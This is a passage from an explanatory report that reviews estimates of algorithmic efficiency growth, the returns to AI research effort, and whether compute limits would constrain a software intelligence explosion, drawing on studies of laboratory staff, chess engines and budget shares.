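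Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, depended on a model's training computation, release period and developer. Progress shared across the field made computation 7.5 times as effective between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, which implies a gain of roughly 3.5-fold a year. On a mathematics test, the shared gain was 11-fold.

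Over the same period, the training computation of the best model in their data rose nearly 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. However, the increase is from Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and Llama 2 was already well behind the frontier, since OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the training computation of notable models. At that rate, computation and shared algorithmic progress would have contributed about equally.

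Mertens and colleagues estimate that the most efficient developer gets about 61 times as much from its computation as small developers do. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. These differences make it hard to assign AI algorithms a single level of efficiency in a given year. They also mean that the most efficient way to reach a modest score improves much faster than the field as a whole. Among major developers, the computation needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

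Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured this kind of progress directly. For each of several capability levels, Scher drew a line through the models that set successive lows for the training computation used to reach it. The computation required fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which reflects how few models each one is based on. Scher distinguishes this "catch-up" rate from progress at the frontier, because a follower already knows that the goal is achievable and can train on the output of the leader's model, a technique called distillation.

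### What it costs to run a model

Everything so far concerns training. For inference, which means running a finished model, the usual evidence of progress is falling prices. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given amount of text at equal performance fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025, at rates that varied widely by task. Tadepalli cites declines ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

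Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, so falling prices overstate algorithmic progress. A separate study by Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. They used only open-weight models, which any company can download and offer, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then removed the hardware improvement of about 1.3-fold a year. According to Tadepalli, the remaining improvement was 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

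This is close to the old threefold estimate for training, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Byrnes thinks most of the inference gain comes from distilling ever larger models into small ones. If so, progress in inference also depends on someone continuing to train larger models.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public data and recipes | 1.6-fold |
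| Gundlach | Small model, data held constant | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Innovations since 2012, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues' price study | Inference, open-weight models | 3.2-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Gains shared by all developers | about 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, linked benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16- to 60-fold |

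The lowest estimates of algorithmic progress come from small training runs, where improvements that depend on scale contribute little. They are also based on public methods, so they exclude any that the leading companies keep secret.

Estimates also depend on the task. The speedrun and the study of removed innovations measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, while the higher estimates are based on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Developers can choose training data that resembles a benchmark, and some of the gain may not carry over to other work. Linking benchmarks also changes what is measured over time, as harder tests replace easier ones, whereas the early studies used a single standard for years.

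Distillation raises the figures further because researchers usually count only the computation used to train the small model and leave out the larger model that taught it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation. Someone without a teacher model could not have reached that performance with so little computation.

Companies with closed models rarely disclose how much computation they used, so the estimates rely on open models and a few informed guesses. Scher notes that OpenAI's o1 probably reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and perhaps with less computation, but the analysis omits o1 for lack of a good estimate. Including it would make progress at that level look slower. Excluding both Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowered the weighted average from 60-fold to 44-fold but did not change the median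 of 16-fold.

Most training estimates also miss much of what developers do after pretraining, the initial stage when a model learns from a large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that capability gains increasingly come from this later work, known as post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved on some benchmarks by as much as if they had used about ten times the training computation. But these models also use more computation for every answer, so part of the gain comes from shifting computation from training to inference.

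Epoch AI's article gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. The central figure looks high as a long-run average. As the article notes, it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. Better data could explain part of that gain, and progress may have sped up recently.

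### Which rate matters for what?

For research labour, the relevant rate is how fast inference becomes more efficient. If a company's chips can run 1,000 AI systems doing research work, and better algorithms cut the computation per task by a factor of 3.2, the same chips can run 3,200. More efficient training does not change that number directly, so Tadepalli gives the price study half the weight in a pooled estimate and divides the rest equally among three training-based figures. The result is 0.92 in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. One of the training figures is only 1.09-fold a year, what remains of Gundlach and colleagues' total after removing the scale-dependent changes.

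The progress that matters for the best models' capability is how much more developers get from a frontier-sized training run, including post-training and any gains that depend on scale. No study measures this directly, because doing so would require training old designs at a modern scale, which is very expensive. The linked-benchmark estimate of 6-fold comes closest, but the evidence as a whole supports a rough rate of several-fold a year better than any precise number. Catch-up rates of 16-fold or more are a poor guide to progress at the frontier, though they show how soon others can afford to copy what the leaders have done.

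The returns to research, r, depend directly on which rate of algorithmic progress is used. With the same growth in research effort, a rate of 6-fold a year gives an r almost four times as large as a rate of 1.6-fold a year.

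## How much research effort does each AI improvement take?

When algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the returns to research, r, equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. Effort is also hard to measure. Companies know how many people they employ, but they publish little about what those people do, and it isn't obvious which of them to count.

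### Counting the researchers

Most recent estimates use the total staff of the leading AI laboratories. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, according to figures that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used in 2025. Tadepalli cites growth across the laboratories of about 140% a year, or 2.4-fold, since ChatGPT's release. The two figures are close, but the second includes OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill also say that AI companies almost double their staff each year, which is slower than their figure for OpenAI.

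These figures count all employees, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that the number of researchers may grow at a different rate. A company with a popular product also needs salespeople, lawyers and support staff. If it hires them faster than it hires researchers, total staff overstates the growth of research effort and makes r look too low. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately.

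A headcount also treats all researchers as equally able. Tadepalli notes that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Research effort has grown more slowly than staff if laboratories hired the strongest people first, but faster if high pay has since attracted stronger people. Bloom and colleagues accounted for talent by dividing research spending by a wage, but that is harder in AI, where much of the spending goes on computing. Cunningham and colleagues know of no ready-made price index that fits this mix of spending, because computing gets cheaper quickly and wages don't.

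The laboratories also use ideas from people they don't employ. Residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network, came from computer vision research and are now standard in language models. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of the companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year. A narrower count is also defensible, because methods developed outside the big companies may not work at the scale of the largest models. Erdil and colleagues note that the choice between counts matters most in a young field, where a narrow count starts from a low base and can grow much faster than a broad one.

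### Dividing one growth rate by the other

Tadepalli's calculation uses growth rates in log points. A growth rate in log points is the natural logarithm of the factor by which something grows in a year. Staff growth of 2.36-fold a year is ln 2.36, or 0.86 log points, and efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year is 0.92. Log points add up where growth factors multiply, so three years at 0.86 make 2.58 log points, which is a 13-fold increase. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.69, converts them into doublings. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.33 times a year and staff about 1.24 times, which gives

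r = g_A / g_S = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

At this value, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. When Tadepalli allowed for uncertainty in both growth rates, the 95% interval for r ran from 0.45 to 2.52, and r exceeded 1 in 56% of the simulations.

Cunningham and colleagues get almost the same value with a broader measure of effort that counts both researchers and experiment compute, weighting the growth of each by its share of research spending. No company publishes a full breakdown of that spending, but the weights don't affect the result because the paper assumes that staff and experiment compute each grew about threefold a year. It also assumes threefold growth in efficiency, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

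Ho and Whitfill did a similar calculation but used faster growth in computing. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, or 1.3 log points. They gave computing two thirds of the weight and labor one third, based partly on a 2024 budget with $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing. With these weights, research effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 log points a year. Efficiency grew at 1.1 log points a year, so r is about 0.96.

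The next table divides three of the efficiency rates reported earlier by three possible measures of effort.

| Research effort counted | Growth of effort per year | r if efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year | r if 2.5-fold | r if 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of leading laboratories | 2.4-fold | 0.55 | 1.07 | 2.1 |
| Staff and experiment compute | 3.2-fold | 0.41 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| Research and engineering staff, whole sector | 1.2-fold | 2.3 | 4.4 | 8.7 |

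The highest value is more than twenty times the lowest, and every growth rate in the table has some published support. Counting only researchers could also change the estimates. If a laboratory's total staff grew 2.36-fold while its research staff only doubled, the central estimate would rise from 1.07 to 1.33.

The two growth rates behind the 1.07 also cover different periods, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The staff figures start in late 2022, while the efficiency figure combines prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with studies that go back to 2012. The calculation therefore partly compares efficiency gains from a decade of research with hiring during a three-year boom.

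### Estimates from chess and from published papers

The best data on software progress come from computer chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes before adopting them. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day. They measured efficiency by converting gains in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength, into equivalent savings in computation. On their scale, a gain of about 99 Elo points equals a doubling of efficiency.

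This gave them 255 observations between 2013 and 2024, enough to estimate the duplication parameter, λ, and the difficulty parameter, β, separately. They fitted a version of Jones's equation that allows for random jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to use a small neural network to judge positions. The best fit had λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so r was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Tests use computing power as well as developers' ideas, so r isn't purely a return to labour.

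Dividing Stockfish's 55% annual efficiency growth by the 23% annual growth in testing gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of r. The ratio equals r only when efficiency grows at a constant rate. It is higher than r when growth is slowing and lower when growth is speeding up. At the fitted values, Stockfish was improving much faster than the growth in testing could sustain. The estimates for AI laboratories all use this simple division, and Cunningham and colleagues leave unsteady growth to future work.

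For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate of progress between 2012 and 2022, when efficiency doubled every nine months. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote papers that OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, labels as both computer vision and deep learning. One average can't determine three unknown parameters, so they used a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. They deliberately started with a wide range for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 37. The data moved the median to 1.44 and narrowed the interval to 0.82 to 2.42.

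Simple division gives 1.45, so the Bayesian method mainly added a margin of error. The median for λ was 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. That is hard to believe if researchers sometimes repeat each other's work, and it suggests that the data provide little information about λ or β individually.

The same method gave 1.58 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for SAT solvers, programs that look for solutions to logical formulas. Erdil and colleagues derived the efficiency figure for SAT solvers by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a statement in a paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

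Ho and Whitfill took a similar approach in 2025 but counted papers instead of authors. They found an r of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on this work to put r between 1.2 and 1.9 across three fields of AI. Tadepalli also lists a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

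| Source | Evidence | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess, tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Laboratory staff and experiment compute | 1.0 | not given |
| Tadepalli | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
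| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The central estimates are fairly close together, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because three of the seven come from computer vision and several use the same few studies of efficiency. They also measure different things. Epoch AI points out that the vision figures concern the computation needed for training, while the reinforcement learning figure concerns how much experience a system needs. Epoch AI gives the most weight to the chess estimate because it has the best data, although chess is the least similar to the work of an AI laboratory.

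All of these values lie between the two main benchmarks from other fields. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5 for computer chips and 0.3 for the American economy, and Erdil and colleagues re-estimated the economy's figure at about 0.25. Algorithms therefore seem to have needed much more extra research per doubling than chips did, and much less than the economy as a whole. At the laboratories' rate of hiring, efficiency would eventually grow more than 70-fold a year if AI algorithms had returns like those of chips, and about 1.3-fold a year if they had returns like the economy's.

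### What the trends leave out

When research effort and productivity both follow smooth exponential trends, researchers can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, and more years of the same trends add little. Erdil and colleagues show this with American data from 1948 to 2014, in which the logarithms of research effort and productivity had a correlation of 0.974. That made the 67 years of data worth about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could not even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. The staff figures for AI laboratories cover a much shorter period, only a few years of rapid growth.

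Even estimates of r are reliable only if research effort caused the progress. But progress also increases research effort, because investors give laboratories money to hire when AI is improving. To separate the two effects, Erdil and colleagues looked for something that had changed the effort behind Stockfish without otherwise affecting its progress, but they found nothing suitable.

Growth in computing power also makes r hard to estimate. Epoch AI observes that hardware and software have improved at similarly fast rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. If we count only staff as research effort, we attribute to them gains that came from having more chips for experiments, so r is too high as a measure of what researchers alone achieve. Including experiment compute in research effort corrects for some of this, but the estimate then depends on guesses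 about how companies divide their budgets.

Data cause a similar problem. Patel and Han found that better datasets contributed more than better model recipes to the progress of small models. A staff count includes researchers who write a better filter for web text, but it leaves out outside experts paid to write examples, even though their work also improves efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of what laboratories spend on data.

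Leaving out computing power and purchased data makes r look too high, while leaving out academic research or counting salespeople makes it look too low. An r near 1 is a reasonable central guess, but the evidence can't show whether it is above or below 1.

### Did faster hiring speed up progress?

A change in the rate of hiring should be more informative than a steady trend. If the laboratories began to expand faster after ChatGPT's release, Jones's equation predicts that efficiency growth rose gradually as a result.

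Suppose that staff and efficiency both grew by 0.5 log points a year, or 1.65-fold, until the end of 2022, and that staff growth then jumped to 0.86 log points a year. Three years later, efficiency would be growing about 2.3-fold a year if λ and β were both 1, and about 2.1-fold if both were 0.5.

In Romer's model, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so the 13-fold increase in laboratory staff would have raised efficiency growth to more than 700-fold a year. Every estimate of progress at the frontier is far lower, so the model fails if laboratory staff are the right measure of effort. If the right measure is staff across the whole sector, which grew 23% a year, the model predicts growth of about 2.5-fold a year, which is plausible.

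The published estimates appear to show that progress sped up. The study of language models from 2012 to 2023 found that efficiency grew nearly threefold a year, while the study that linked benchmarks found sixfold growth among more recent models. Ho and Whitfill suggest that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models. But the two studies used different methods, and the uncertainty in each is much larger than the change that Jones's equation predicts. A proper test needs one consistent measure of efficiency from before and after 2022, and staff figures that start well before the hiring boom.

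Even a clear acceleration would not show that hiring caused it, because the laboratories were also buying far more chips. Staff numbers are also becoming a poorer measure of effort because AI systems now do some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

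### Signs in the research literature

Academic papers offer indirect evidence about whether AI research is getting harder. If newcomers have to master more earlier work, as Benjamin Jones argues in his work on the "burden of knowledge", teams should grow and papers should cite more sources. In a sample of 5,186 AI papers from twelve long-running journals and conferences, the average numbers of authors and references both rose between the early 1980s and 2023. Both rose faster among 1,422 prominent preprints from 2012 onwards.

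This is weak evidence, because academic customs could produce the same pattern. Students under pressure to publish more papers may join more teams, and journals may expect longer reference lists. The sample also mixes new and established authors, so it can't show whether newcomers need more help than they used to.

A much larger study suggests that researchers increasingly work on the same things. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They picked out the most distinctive keywords in each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords get equal attention and approaches 1 if a few get nearly all of it. The coefficient was stable until 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33. AI's share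 of the papers grew from 40% to over 55%. When researchers switched between AI, computer systems and theory, 54% of the moves were into AI.

Reviewers' average confidence in their judgments also fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, across 73,089 reviews. Lu and colleagues suggest that conferences struggle to match papers with experts, partly because so many reviewers are new to the field.

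Lu and colleagues tracked the supply of ideas by counting a noun as an idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer, then declined both times. The number of nouns in use later fell below the ceiling that a fitted growth curve predicted, and the gap was larger after the Transformer than after AlexNet. The researchers conclude that bigger breakthroughs are exhausted faster because they draw researchers away from the varied work that could lead to the next one. They add that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite claim about large language models.

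This kind of crowding would mostly lower λ in Jones's equation, even if ideas were no harder to find. The distinction matters for funders, who could reduce crowding by supporting a wider range of work but could do little about a shortage of good ideas.

Nouns are a poor measure of technical progress, however, because a field may drop many terms when one method replaces several worse ones. Algorithmic efficiency kept rising quickly while the vocabulary of computer science narrowed, so the narrowing has not yet stopped progress, though it may affect the next breakthrough. The papers also omit work that the leading companies keep secret.

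### Experiments that would help

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of the existing data will add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. They suggest controlled training runs to separate the effects of data and algorithms, which Patel and Han have since done with small models. Another proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can find good ideas with small runs, and computing power is less of a constraint.

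Cunningham and colleagues also suggest varying the number of researchers at random. This could separate λ from β, which the trend lines can't do. Technology hardly changes over a few months, so difficulty is about the same for every team. If a team with twice as many researchers makes progress 1.4 times as fast, λ is about 0.5. Combined with an r of 1 from the long-run trend, that would put β at about 0.5 too. But an experiment inside one company would miss work that duplicates what its competitors are doing, so λ for the whole industry could be lower.

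Such trials would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues mention using AI systems in place of the extra human researchers, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. A survey would cost very little, but managers who have never seen such a change would have to guess. Only the few organisations that can afford to train the largest models could run tests at that scale.

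Better reporting would improve the estimates without any experiments. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Those figures would replace the guessed budget shares used to calculate r, but λ and β would still be hard to separate as long as all three kinds of spending grew together.

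## Do researchers or computing power limit AI research?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. They also cite similar ratios for Chinese companies.

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 50 experiments a month, and its 100 researchers already propose 500. If it hires another 100 people, they may help it choose better experiments, but it can still run only 50. The number of researchers would then be a poor guide to the pace of progress, and adding more, human or artificial, would do little to speed it up. In a laboratory with idle chips and too few ideas worth testing, the number of researchers would matter a great deal.

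People in the field disagree about what limits AI research. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant called human time "a very key constraint on progress", while another saw no obvious limit to self-improvement except perhaps data.

### Research effort with two inputs

So far, research effort (S) has been a single quantity. Economists often split such a quantity into two inputs, here experiment compute (K) and research labour (L):

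S = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute contributes. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. It is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, σ:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

σ determines how much a company shifts from researchers to compute when wages rise. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company that wants the most research for its money will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. At σ = 1, it uses twice as much, and the split of its budget stays the same. At σ = 2, it uses four times as much, and compute takes a larger share of the budget. At σ = 0.5, it uses only about 1.4 times as much, and compute's share falls.

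When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1 (so ρ is negative), they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. When σ is exactly 1, the equation simplifies to S = K^γ · L^(1−γ), and extra labour always helps, but less than if compute grew with it.

### How much could unlimited labour achieve?

If the inputs are complements, there is a limit to how much extra researchers can speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Tom Davidson calculates this limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson sets today's labour and compute both to 1 and gives them equal weights, so today's research effort is also 1. Compute then stays at 1 while labour grows. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

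S = 0.5^(1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.5 this limit is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could make progress only four times as fast as today. At ρ = −0.2 the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, and at ρ = 0 there is no limit. The table also shows results from the same equation for smaller increases in labour.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
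| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

The value of ρ hardly matters when labour grows tenfold. Davidson considers the difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 minor until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000, but the table shows a threefold gap between them at a factor of 1,000.

The limits also depend heavily on giving researchers and compute equal weight. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the limit at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. The limits also hold only if progress is proportional to research effort. If the duplication parameter, λ, is 0.5, a 32-fold increase in effort makes progress only about 5.7 times as fast.

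Near the limit, adding labour hardly raises research effort, so if β is above zero, progress would slow from its maximum speed, as it would after a hiring freeze.

### Can factories tell us about laboratories?

For years, nobody had estimated σ for AI research, so the debate relied on estimates from other industries. In a passage that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI cites a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. With equal weights, that would limit the speed-up to about fivefold. Epoch AI concluded that a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration through better software alone, would end before efficiency had risen tenfold, though it acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI. Davidson reports economic estimates of ρ ranging from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply that the speed-up is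 limited to between about 2 and 100 times.

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. The manufacturing estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while a large supply of automated researchers could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, which is about the maximum that the manufacturing figure allows for any amount of labour, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

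The time available to adapt also matters. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well until it has bought new machines or changed how it works. Charles Jones has suggested that companies eventually find production methods suited to whatever they have plenty of, which would explain why σ looks close to 1 in the long run. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, but that seems optimistic if they need experiments to find out which way of working is best.

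AI researchers also have options that manufacturers don't. They can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop them early when the results look poor. Some improvements, such as better software for using an existing model, need little experimental computing. Davidson argues that if any one of these routes avoids the compute limit, researchers will switch to it. Davidson therefore considers a limit below tenfold implausible and puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. This estimate is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and the two sides dispute the size of the limit. Neither the estimate nor the manufacturing figure is strong evidence about AI research.

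### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first direct estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research it wants to do. The two-input equation then implies

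ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of computing. If one plots compute per employee against the relative price of labour, both on logarithmic scales, σ is the slope of the line.

In this version, σ was 2.58, meaning that when the relative price of computing halved, the laboratories used about six times as much of it per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute would be strong substitutes, and more researchers could still speed up progress even if chips were scarce.

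But an experiment that was informative in 2016 may reveal little about a frontier model trained with thousands of times more computation. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest model. They estimated σ at −0.10, which is below the minimum of zero in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments are perfect complements, and extra researchers achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

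A simplified example shows how the same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and runs ten large experiments a year. Wages stay the same and the price of compute halves, but the frontier model becomes eight times as large, so the laboratory buys eight times as much compute to keep running ten experiments. If we measure raw compute, the price halves and purchases per researcher rise eightfold, so σ is 3. If we measure experiments, the price of each one quadruples and the laboratory still runs ten, so σ is 0.

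The choice between the two versions therefore depends on what researchers need from their chips. Whitfill and Wu note that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed a great deal. This is evidence against the raw-compute version, but it does not prove the other, because both could be wrong.

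The data are also weak. Nobody outside the laboratories knew how much compute they had used for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate that 90% of the compute went to experiments implies that research used nine times as much compute as training. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio was always the same, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over time.

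The problem is worse for the second version. Fixing the ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the fitted equation, so relative prices can help explain only the number of employees. As a result, an estimate near zero is much less informative than it looks.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis on different subsets of the data and with different price measures.

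| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different price of computing | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. However, with the different measure of computing prices, the raw-compute estimate falls below 1, which would make the inputs mild complements. The estimate is too close to 1 to tell from the data whether the true value is above or below it.

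The assumption that companies buy the cheapest mix of researchers and computing power is also doubtful for laboratories that double their staff in a year. They may want more researchers than they can recruit, or more chips than their suppliers can deliver. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Chan and colleagues think the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must keep growing in proportion to frontier training runs. Better algorithms alone would not let researchers run more experiments at a given fraction of frontier scale. If they halve the computation needed for an experiment, they also halve what the frontier model needs, and developers would normally use the saving to train a more capable model.

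If researchers instead keep the capability of their experimental models fixed, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments. Davidson therefore disputes the claim that a fixed stock of chips means a fixed number of experiments. His argument holds only if experiments on older models still help researchers improve future ones.

Scale-dependent improvements are a reason for doubt, because their full benefit appears only in large models. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic changes that help most at scale are roughly those that need the most compute to find and validate. However, researchers already predict the performance of large models from series of small ones, and Chan and colleagues suggest that more research could improve these predictions. Such predictions can still be wrong, as the 2020 formula for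 dividing training budgets was at larger scales.

The history of the field also makes it hard to believe that raw compute and labour are strong complements. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by three or four, so compute per researcher has risen at least 10,000-fold. If σ had been 0.7 throughout and the two inputs mattered equally today, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have raised research effort by less than 2%, which few people who remember the period would accept.

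This objection doesn't apply to near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less. Davidson argues that the number has fallen over the past decade because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If the number of such experiments strictly limited algorithmic progress, progress should have slowed, but it didn't. However, what matters may be the number within each leading company, where research budgets grew along with the models. OpenAI's 2024 compute split would have allowed about 900 experiments, each using 1% of the compute that went into its final training runs. A company that can run that many large experiments may not yet be limited by their number.

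### Dividing the credit for past progress

The value of σ matters most when labour and compute grow at very different rates for a long time. For smaller changes, it is enough to know how much each input contributes now, and one way to estimate this is to look at budgets. In a competitive market, a company that spends well should get the same benefit from its last dollar of compute as from its last dollar of wages, so each input's share of spending shows how strongly research effort responds to it.

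Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, relied on this reasoning when they gave compute two thirds of the weight. In the simplified equation with σ = 1, ten times the labour on the same chips would raise research effort only 2.2-fold. The returns to labour alone are a third of r, the returns to research. This brings all of their estimates below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

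Another approach is to ask researchers what they would do with more computing power or more staff. Drawing on interviews and surveys, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress, assumes that ten times the experiment compute would give about 2.5 times the research effort. A hundred times as many people (or AI systems) writing code would only double it, and the forecasters think a hundredfold increase in research labour of all kinds might triple it. Their model limits the gain from coding labour to 15-fold, however much a laboratory adds. They think the quality of researchers matters much more than the quantity.

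These gains look smaller than the budget shares imply, since a weight of two thirds would turn ten times the compute into 4.6 times the effort. The difference probably comes from duplication. The AI Futures Project defines research effort as proportional to the speed of progress, so its measure already includes λ. If λ is 0.6, the budget shares imply a 2.5-fold gain from either ten times the compute or a hundred times the labour, close to the forecasters' figures.

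One can also combine a survey-style estimate with growth rates. Suppose that a laboratory with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for labour. Suppose also that hardware grows fourfold a year and that staff, adjusted for ability, doubles. Because of duplication, twice the staff is worth only as much as the old staff working 1.6 times as fast. In log points, research effort then grows by

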